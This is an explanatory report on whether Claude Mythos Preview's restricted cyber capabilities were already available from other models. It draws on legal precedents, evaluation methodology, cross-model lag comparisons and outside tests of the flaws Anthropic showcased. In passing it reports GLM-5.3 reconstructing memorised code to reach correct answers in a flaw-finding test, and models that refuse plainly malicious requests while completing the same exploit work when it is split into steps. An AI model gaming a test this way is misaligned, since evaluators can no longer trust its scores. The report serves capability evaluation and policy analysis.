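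*Spycatcher* was published in the United States in July 1987 and immediately became a bestseller. British travellers brought copies home, and others ordered them by telephone. The government did not try to stop them because it thought an import ban would probably fail. Two weeks after the book's release, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, voted three to two to keep the newspapers under the injunctions. Lord Brandon, in the majority, accepted that most of the damage had already happened, but thought the courts might still discourage other officers from writing memoirs. Lord Bridge, dissenting, thought it was plainly too late to protect any secret. The Lords ended the injunctions in October 1988, after the trial, because worldwide sales had destroyed the book's secrecy.

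The newspapers took their complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled on it in *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991). The judges found by fourteen votes to ten that the injunctions had not violated freedom of expression before 30 July 1987, when the Lords renewed them. For most of that time the book had existed only as a manuscript, and nobody knew exactly what secrets it would reveal. The judges unanimously found a violation for the period after that date, when the information was already freely available.

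The judges said the government's case had undergone "a curious metamorphosis", a phrase they took from one of the English judges. The government had first tried to keep information secret. Once the information was no longer secret, it sought to protect the security service's reputation and deter other authors. The judges did not think these new aims were enough to justify restraining the press. If an AI developer changes its reason for a restriction after others have caught up, people should likewise examine the new reason separately.

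But the Court accepted throughout that protecting national security was a genuine purpose of the injunctions. It explained that it had to do more than check whether a government had acted carefully and in good faith, because a government can be honest and still impose an unnecessary restriction.

Judge Louis-Edmond Pettiti, in a partial dissent that one colleague joined, had the impression that the government had been severe less to protect confidentiality than because it feared the public would learn of irregularities in MI5. He observed that books and television programmes had already revealed much of the material before the first injunction, that other countries let retired intelligence chiefs publish memoirs, and that the British government never prosecuted Wright. Prior availability was thus only part of his evidence about motive. The majority did not adopt his inference.

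The British courts also had to decide whether it matters that something will soon be available. The *Sunday Times* had printed its first extract two days before the book came out in the United States. The Lords held that the coming publication was no excuse, and the newspaper had to hand over its profits from the extract. A developer that expects others to have the same capability in six months can similarly argue that the capability is not available yet.

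### Selective coverage as evidence of motive

An American case comes closer to the critics' argument. In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors, to protect them from harm. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled the law unconstitutional by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the Court's opinion, which four other justices joined.

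California relied on research by the psychologist Craig Anderson. But Anderson had acknowledged that violent games had about as large an effect as violence on television, and that researchers had found the same effects in children who watched Bugs Bunny cartoons or looked at a picture of a gun. California restricted none of these. Scalia called the law "wildly underinclusive", meaning that it left out much of what caused the supposed harm. He wrote that this raised "serious doubts about whether the government is in fact pursuing the interest it invokes", and that California might instead be disfavouring one kind of speaker.

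The law also let a child have any of these games if a parent, or even an aunt or uncle, agreed, and nobody had to check that the adult was really a relative. Scalia thought this was no way to address a serious social problem.

He draws his inference about purpose from California's decision to leave the other sources alone, not from the fact that children could find violence elsewhere. The distinction matters for AI because a company can restrict only its own products, while a legislature can at least try to regulate games, cartoons and films together. If a rival publishes an equally capable model, the company did not choose to leave that capability available.

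Scalia also considered how much the law would add to the games industry's voluntary rating system, which already kept many violent games from unaccompanied children. He denied that the state had a compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of further progress. His reasoning resembles the argument from marginal risk, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motive.

The Court doubted the law's purpose without finding that California had acted in bad faith. Scalia wrote that the Court did not mean to disparage the concerns behind the law. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result because he thought the law too vague, called it well intentioned. California lost because a state that restricts speech must meet a very demanding standard and bears the risk if the evidence is unclear, so doubt about the law's purpose was enough to defeat it.

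### What carries over to AI models

Most of the Part 768 criteria transfer well to AI, with some changes. Availability in fact should mean availability to the people the restriction is meant to stop. The regulations ordinarily don't count an item as available to a friendly country if the only foreign supplier requires a comparable licence under controls coordinated with the United States. Similarly, a rival's model that only vetted customers can use isn't available to a criminal who would fail the vetting.

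For AI, the foreign-source criterion depends on who controls the alternative, so a developer's older model shouldn't count as an outside source if the developer could withdraw it. If the developer keeps selling that model without filters while restricting an equally capable new one, it has created the gap itself, and Scalia's doubt about purpose becomes relevant. That doubt is also relevant if the developer limits a dangerous ability to "trusted" customers but accepts anyone's word that they are trustworthy.

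Quantity works differently for software because one published copy of a model's weights can supply the whole world. Running the model still takes computing power, though, and a large model may need more than a lone attacker can afford. A rival company can offer a closed model to many people, but it can also cut off their access. The Bureau may revisit its findings when conditions change, and critics of AI restrictions should also revisit their conclusions.

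Comparable quality should include every attribute that matters to the restriction's purpose. If the purpose is to prevent misuse, the strength of the other model's safeguards matters as much as its skill, because an equally skilled model that reliably refuses dangerous requests gives an attacker a poor substitute.

These legal duties don't apply to a developer that withholds its own AI model. Britain had to justify the injunctions, and California its law, because they prevented other people from publishing or selling something. The developer prevents nobody else from building or selling a model, and no court will ask it to prove that the restriction is necessary in a democratic society. It also faces nothing like the President's time limit, although it could promise to review the restriction by a certain date.

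Availability elsewhere also affects the burden of a private restriction differently from that of a court injunction. When *Spycatcher* went on sale in America, the injunctions no longer protected any secret but still prevented British newspapers from reporting on it, so they became harder to defend. When a rival offers the same capability as a restricted AI model, the restriction prevents less misuse, but it also burdens legitimate customers less, except those who can't easily switch to the rival.

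This changes when a government decides. If officials order a company to withhold a model, or stop it from giving more customers access, as the White House reportedly did with Mythos, they are restricting what someone else may do. The legal test would depend on the powers they used, but the public could fairly ask them to show that the restriction still prevents harm.

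## How is it shown that a capability is already available elsewhere?

An exporter who claims foreign availability has to prove, among other things, that a foreign alternative exists. With AI models, there is rarely doubt that an alternative exists, because anyone can look up what rivals sell and what is free to download. People argue about whether the alternative is as good, and they use tests to try to settle this.

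To test whether a capability is available elsewhere, testers have to choose a task, a comparator, how much effort and money to spend on each model, and whether to leave the safeguards on. Readers also need to know what the capability costs to use and who did the testing. A mistake in any of these can produce a false match, where the comparator looks as good as the restricted model when it isn't and the restriction looks pointless. It can also produce a false gap, where the comparator looks worse than it is and the restriction looks useful.

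### Which task?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, separates discovery (finding a flaw) from exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). An attacker needs both. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploit development, but that earlier models were already very good at discovery. It is therefore easier to show that discovery is available elsewhere. The startup AISLE, for example, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. A critic who claims that exploit development is also available elsewhere needs separate evidence.

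The length of the task matters too. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, used both short and long tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The 70 short tasks each test a single skill, such as analysing a program without its source code. Eighteen of them suit someone with a technical job and little security experience, 25 call for one to three years' experience, 19 for three to ten, and 8 for more than ten. The long test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, on which an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

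Small differences in skill add up over a long task. Suppose, to simplify, that a model gets one chance at each of the 32 steps. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it finishes the whole sequence about 72% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes about 19% of the time. A tester who uses only short tasks may therefore wrongly conclude that two models are about equally capable. However, a long test can overstate the difference between the models for a skilled criminal who plans the attack himself and wants help with only one step.

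Some tests are too easy to separate good models from better ones. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to the maximum on many of the ones first used to compare them. The maximum may be well below 100%, because some problems are faulty or impossible. One benchmark, ExploitGym, contains 898 real software flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of exploit that earns a mark. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as full marks, so a model that exploited half of the flaws would get about 77%. As of June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart. This makes it easier to claim that one model matches another at finding flaws, and harder to check whether it does.

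A model may also do well because it has seen the answers. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Irregular reviewed transcripts of successful runs and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some runs the remembered code provided an early clue, and in others it only supported a finding the model had already made. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so memory doesn't always favour the comparator. But it makes any model look better at finding flaws than it would be with private software it has never seen.

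*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and found that public benchmarks underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The analysis used only data that could be found with moderate effort. If its finding is right, a critic who relies on public benchmarks will tend to conclude too early that open models have matched a closed model's capability.

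### Compared with what?

The comparison should be with something that people excluded by the restriction could use instead. An open-weight model is usually the strongest choice, because its developer can't withdraw it. A fair test needs the best open-weight model for the task, since a weaker one would make the gap look larger than it is. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier, while V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier.

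A rival's service is a fair comparison only if the people in question can buy it. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the evaluation company Vals found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81% of its objectives on simulated networks, and a downloadable DeepSeek model met 73%. Only the DeepSeek model was open to everyone, so a critic could not fairly use the OpenAI model to show that somebody else's restriction was useless.

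Testers can also use web search or a human expert as the comparator. Comparing with web search measures how much a model adds to what people could do before AI. If a free model already adds just as much, this comparison will overstate what restricting a second model prevents. A human expert is a realistic substitute for a government or a well-funded gang, which could pay for the 20 expert hours that AISI estimates for its simulated network, but not for a teenager working alone.

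Testers must also use the version of the model that was restricted. Epoch AI points out that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early one that Anthropic used internally and a much stronger one that it gave to its partners in April. Some evaluators had tested only the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, and people who relied on those scores wrongly concluded that the restricted version was also close to GPT-5.5.

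### Effort and budget

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, which is how hard the testers try to get a good result from it. The number of attempts alone can change the result dramatically. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in 12 attempts 93% of the time. According to Epoch AI, AISI reports average success rates for single attempts, whereas OpenAI gives a model credit for a hacking challenge if any of 12 attempts succeeds.

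The Irregular test result is easy to misread when compared with other models' scores. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios, or 23%, at least once. Epoch AI lists scores on the same benchmark of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, but those are the percentages of all runs that succeeded, so GLM-5.3's 23% doesn't place it between them. GLM-5.3 would score 23% on that measure only if it had succeeded on every run of its three scenarios, so its score is probably much lower.

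Budget matters as well. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes as it works. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of work by Lyptus Research, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When the testers ran its failures again with 10 million tokens, that rose to 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that this measure had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so a rise of 3.4 times is equal to about ten months of progress. A tester who gave one model the small budget and an identical model the large one could report a ten-month lag between them. (Part of the rise may be luck, because running only the failures again gives the model extra chances.)

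AISI gave every model five attempts at each narrow task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It then checked that the open models still matched the same closed ones with 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks. But it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it says its results probably underestimate them slightly. This would make the gap between open and closed models look larger than it is.

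*How far behind are open models* warns that companies hosting open models can serve them in a degraded form, which may make the models seem further behind than they are. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, avoided this problem in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by running the model on its own rented servers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, without which the scores were 5–10% lower.

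Scores from different testers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, with marks for each of 16 stages towards a complete exploit. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% in early July 2026, but listed it at 24% two weeks later in a joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 (CAISI, 2026).

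The differences are much larger when testers count only complete exploits. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded 56 successes in 410 attempts for Mythos Preview, or 14%, and 50 for GLM-5.3, or 12%. In the joint assessment, the strongest closed models reached the most serious outcome, which gives an attacker control of the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, or 49%. The testers may have used different models or different definitions of success. Comparing GLM-5.3's 12% in Anthropic's test with the 49% would suggest a very large gap, although GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were nearly level in Anthropic's test.

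### Safeguards on or off

The purpose of the comparison determines which safeguards should be on. To learn what a restriction prevents, testers should measure what the restricted model can do with its safeguards off. If the safeguards are on, every refusal counts as a failure, and a weaker model may appear to match the restricted one. Most outsiders can't switch the safeguards off, so they are especially likely to make this error.

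A rival's public service should be tested with its safeguards on, because that is the version criminals get. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their outer filters disabled to measure the most the models could do. They also reported that four publicly released closed models had completed "The Last Ones". The public can buy those models only with the filters on, so their success doesn't show that the public can buy the ability to attack a network.

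Refusals offer little protection in an open-weight model because users can remove them. They also depend on how a request looks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step. The model likewise refused none of the safety nonprofit SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A tester who saw only the refusals of malicious requests might wrongly conclude that the capability was unavailable. CAISI treats its figures as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because it left the refusals in place.

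### Cost and skill

AISI calculated the cost of each attempt at the developers' advertised prices. A full run on the simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

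Giving each model the same number of tokens therefore means spending much less on the cheaper model. For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could buy about 70 with V4-Pro. If V4-Pro fails because it is unlucky or loses track of the task, some of those runs might succeed, and the equal-token test would have shown a false gap between the models. If it fails because it doesn't know how to do one of the steps, more runs won't help. AISI couldn't tell from its results whether models stalled because they lacked cyber skill or because they couldn't keep a long plan going.

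The user's skill can push the error the other way. In one Anthropic test, GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, turned publicly known flaws into a working exploit with eight hours of computing, $20.40 in fees and 20 minutes of human attention. But that attention came from professional security researchers, who knew what to ask for and could recognise when the work was going wrong. A beginner might spend 20 hours and fail. Expert testers can show that a model matches the restricted one when experts use it, but the restriction may mainly stop beginners.

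### Who ran the test?

Developers have an obvious interest in making their models look good, so their claims can suggest that a model matches a competitor's when it doesn't. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for similar token use. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on unpublished software tasks that CAISI had written, and found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, an older model than either.

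It is harder to tell how the GLM-5.3 results serve Anthropic's interests. Its finding that a free model nearly equals Mythos Preview weakened the case for continuing to restrict Mythos Preview. The finding also strengthened Anthropic's argument that Z.ai's release was dangerous, which may help Anthropic because its products compete with free models. Outside testing supports part of the finding. Fasano and colleagues cite an earlier CAISI assessment that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but that doesn't establish that it equals Mythos Preview.

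Other testers also have something to gain. A startup that sells security tools built on cheap models benefits if cheap models turn out to be good enough. Government institutes don't sell models, but CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to stay ahead of China's, so it might be biased towards finding that Chinese models are behind. However, it reported that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of a leading American model from four months earlier, a result the US government probably didn't want.

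The comparison is also hard to check because the developer decides who can test a restricted model. Outsiders often have to trust the reported score for that model, even though they can test the comparator freely. Epoch AI had to base its review largely on scores published by developers, government institutes and partner companies, and it couldn't confirm the details of one company's test.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

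Evaluators often summarize a comparison as a lag, the number of months between an open model and the closed model with about the same score. The table lists the main measurements from 2026, including a cyber comparison by Epoch AI that Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
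| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, simulated network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | None (weaker than Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all abilities | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
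| Epoch AI's cyber index, from Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, all abilities | Best available since January | Various | 4 months on average |

AISI's headline figure is a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. It presents the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The figure fits GLM-5.2 well, but not V4-Pro's poor result on the simulated network. AISI gives less weight to the network results because they come from only a few tests. The simulated networks also lack active defenders, so they won't show whether one model is better at avoiding detection. Even the tougher network that AISI used in December 2026 had automated protection but nobody responding to alarms, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*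 (2026).

CAISI combines results from many benchmarks with a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each problem *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is:

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI finds the model abilities and problem difficulties that best fit all the results, then sets the scale so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a problem by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem would have about a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher. The method lets CAISI compare models that were given different tests, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. That assumption fails for a model that is excellent at short tasks and poor at long ones, and its score will depend on which kind of task it was tested on more often.

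One comparison can leave open whether a capability is already available elsewhere, as with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026. AISI and CAISI found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2, but did not gain control of the target on any of the benchmark's 41 flaws. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the network once in ten attempts, whereas the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

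Critics could cite the one complete run to show that the ability to attack a small, weakly defended network would soon be free. Developers could reply that K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit in any attempt. Both would be right about the measure they chose. The samples are also small, so a model with a true success rate of 7% would still fail all 41 attempts about one time in twenty. AISI and CAISI called the evaluation preliminary and estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

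In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's own index of cyber ability. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, and two models from April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, scored 162 and 165. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warned that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

### Why the lags differ

Part of the difference is only a matter of when the clock stops. AISI counts from the release of the closed model to the release of the open one. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the headline figure for Epoch AI, and Mantell and Stewart express it as six to seven months before their October newsletter. But Kumari dates the release of GLM-5.3 to August. Counting to August, as AISI would, gives a lag of about four or five months, much closer to AISI's figure for narrow tasks. (Z.ai widened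 access to GLM-5.3 in stages, so the day on which anyone could download it may have been later.)

Both ways of counting are legitimate. The time between releases shows how quickly open developers catch up, and the gap to today's frontier shows how out of date the best open model is now. That gap grows every day until someone publishes a better one.

The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. Epoch AI found a longer lag for cyber than for general ability, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, so cyber ability doesn't always spread more slowly. Cyber tests that end in a complete exploit or a captured network tend to show a wider gap than short exercises. General indexes average over many subjects, including school-style mathematics, where the models are now almost level. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview scored 98.6% and 99.5% on one mathematics contest, but 21.4%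 and 57.2% on ExploitBench.

Developers don't improve their models at a steady rate. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview's cyber ability was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. When one company makes a jump like that, everyone else falls further behind even if they keep improving at their usual speed. For this reason, AISI warned that its July figure did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

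The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results on exploits. One plausible reason is that a model trained on another's outputs can copy only what the other model produces, and closed models refuse many requests for exploits. If so, restrictions lengthen the lag for the abilities they cover, and general figures for the lag will understate how long those abilities take to spread.

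Measuring the lag in months can also obscure how much the models differ in ability. Epoch AI reports that open models have trailed by an average of four months and 8 points on its general index since January 2026, up from an earlier estimate of three months and about 7 points. Eight points is also the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The leading models have improved faster at some times than at others, so a four-month lag may mean a small difference in ability one year and a large one the next. Even an accurate lag is an average, and it can't replace a direct test of the skill that a developer has restricted.

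### Worst-case training and trials with people

OpenAI used a comparison with existing models to justify a release rather than to criticise a restriction. Before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained them to perform as well as possible on biology and cybersecurity tasks, to find out how dangerous a capable misuser could make them. Even after this training, the models were weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both fields. OpenAI said that this result and the small gain over other open models in biology contributed to its decision to publish.

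The design deals well with one source of error. Ordinary tests measure a model as its developer released it, but anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so a misuser's version may be stronger. If testers retrain only the new model, though, they will exaggerate how much it adds, because misusers could retrain older models too. But the design can't show how much real people would gain from the model, and it lets the developer choose which dangers to test.

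Its conclusions also go out of date quickly. On Epoch AI's general index, the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.8, and at least two open models already available scored higher, which fits OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little. But o3 scores 147.3, and open models have since passed it. Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 in January 2026 and Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April. The finding that an open model was weaker than o3 was reassuring in August 2025, but we can infer little from it about later open models.

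Hong and colleagues measured how well people performed, which none of the model comparisons do. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with AI models or with the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks like those virologists do. The researchers registered their plan in advance and assessed the results without knowing who was in which group.

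In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. This is about four people versus five, a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but this fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

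This is the most direct evidence about uplift, because it includes practical obstacles that benchmarks leave out, such as clumsiness, misread instructions and discouragement. It suggests that restricting mid-2025 models prevented little harm from beginners working in a laboratory over a few weeks. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6%. The trial also can't show how much experts gain, or what effect 2026 models would have.

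It doesn't directly answer the availability question either, because it compared AI with the internet, not with another AI model. A trial to answer that question would need three groups, one with the internet alone, one with the best free model and one with the restricted model. If the two AI groups did equally well and both beat the internet group, both models would be dangerous, but restricting one would prevent almost nothing. If the restricted model's group did best, the free model would not be an equal substitute, even if its benchmark scores were close.

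### A checklist for claims of a match

Anyone who reads that a restricted capability is already available elsewhere can check the claim with these questions:

1. Does the test cover the whole ability that the developer restricted? Finding a flaw is only part of exploiting it, and a short exercise is only part of a long attack.
2. Was the test hard enough to separate the models, and had either of them seen the answers before?
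3. Could the people whom the restriction keeps out have used the comparator on the date in question?
4. Did the testers use the version of the model that the developer restricted, with its safeguards off?
5. If the comparator is a rival's service, did they test the version that the public gets?
6. Did both models have the same number of attempts, a similar budget and the same scoring rule, in the same test?
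7. How much money and expertise did the result take, and would the likely misuser have them?
8. How many attempts or people does the result rest on, and how large a difference could it have missed?
9. Who ran the test, what would they gain from the answer, and can anyone else repeat it?

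## Was Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capability already available when Anthropic restricted it?

Part of it was. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, other models, some of them free, were already good at finding software flaws. But no public model came close to Mythos Preview at turning a flaw into a working attack. Critics of the restriction mostly tested the first ability, while supporters pointed to the second, so both sides could produce good evidence.

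### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic announced the model and the restriction together in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It wrote that Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic justified the restriction by forecasting that others would soon catch up, leaving little time for repairs. It added that some of them might not use these abilities safely, and that the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

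Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. All of these participants could use the model to search for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model.

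Anthropic said it had no plans to release Mythos Preview to everyone. It wanted to eventually offer models of the same class widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test those safeguards on a less risky model first. It treated the expected arrival of rivals as a reason to hurry the repairs, but did not say that it would release the model widely once they arrived.

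On the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the technical case in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found, and the team would not describe the rest, so outsiders had to take most of the claim on trust. The team published digital fingerprints of some undisclosed findings so that readers could later check that it had not invented them after publication. It also hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports. The reviewers gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of the reports and came within one level in 98%.

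Critics could test only the few flaws that were already public and fixed. Most of the argument concerns two of these, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, which is known for its security. Anthropic chose which flaws to show, and outsiders couldn't tell whether they were easier or harder to find than the thousands it withheld.

### Small models and the showcased flaws

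The startup AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, published a rebuttal, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within two days. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, cut the faulty function (a self-contained piece of a program) out of FreeBSD. He told eight small or cheap models what the function did and where its input came from, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including a free model that cost $0.11 per million tokens to run.

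The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One of the eight models, OpenAI's free GPT-OSS-120b, identified the whole flaw and proposed essentially the same fix that OpenBSD's developers had made. Kimi K2, also free, gave a partial analysis. The others missed essential parts, and Qwen3 32B, which had done very well on FreeBSD, classified the code as safe.

Fort also gave more than 25 models a short, harmless program that looks dangerous. Several small free models correctly classified it as harmless, while many expensive ones did not. GPT-OSS-120b, which did best on OpenBSD, got it wrong. He concluded that no model is best at every security task and that the system built around a model matters more than the model. He argued that cheap models run on all the code would find more flaws than one brilliant model run only on the parts guessed to contain them.

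After Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models three times each on both the faulty and the repaired code. All six found the flaw in the faulty code every time. On the repaired code, only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. Three models wrongly reported a flaw in all three runs, one in two runs and one in a single run.

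This weakens the original result a good deal. A model that reports a flaw in any code it receives will always find the real one, and three of the six models behaved that way on this function. Fort accepted the criticism and added the results to his article. He replied that a working product needs a further layer, which AISLE builds, to sort real findings from false ones.

Fort also wrote that his experiments did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves from start to finish. People who cited him were often less careful, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review of the sceptics' arguments by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems to test their security).

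### Tests that gave the models less help

On 17 April Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, published *Needles and haystacks* (2026), a test that came closer to Anthropic's method. Semgrep objected that AISLE's prompts had described how the flaw worked, which is much more than saying what kind of flaw to look for. It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw, asked them only to find the vulnerability, and ran each model eight times per file. The models were Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two that Semgrep classed as open-source, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus.

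In 80 runs, no model gave a completely correct answer. Qwen came closest on OpenBSD, with one run that put the right function first and described two of the flaw's three components. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 put the right function first in two runs and identified part of the problem. Opus 4.6 gave the right FreeBSD function in seven runs, but only after naming a different one.

When Semgrep supplied just the faulty function, the results improved sharply. All three leading closed models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run, and Qwen did so in seven of eight. The OpenBSD flaw remained difficult. Opus 4.6 described all of it in one run and most of it in the other seven, but Gemini missed it all eight times. In one run DeepSeek described the flaw correctly and then concluded that the code was safe.

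A model that finds a flaw one time in ten would miss it in all eight of Semgrep's runs about 43% of the time. Semgrep's result therefore shows that these models were unreliable with a simple request, but not that they would never succeed.

Vidoc Security, which sells a product for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, did better with two of the same models. In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, it started from a file known to contain a flaw, as Semgrep had. It then let the model divide the file into pieces, and sent a separate copy of the model to inspect each one. It tried this three times per model on five of Anthropic's published examples:

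| Software with the flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Missed in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan (cryptography) | Found in 3 of 3 runs | Found in 3 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg (video) | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (cryptography) | Partial | Partial |

Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw every time in Vidoc's tests and never in Semgrep's tests on the whole file. The most likely reason is that Vidoc had the model divide the file into pieces, because Semgrep also got much better answers when it showed the model one function. The model chose the pieces itself, so nobody had to know where in the file the flaw was. Vidoc's result is better evidence than AISLE's first test that the ability was already available, because anyone could buy Opus 4.6 on 7 April, the method needed no hint about the flaw, and scanning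 a file cost less than $30.

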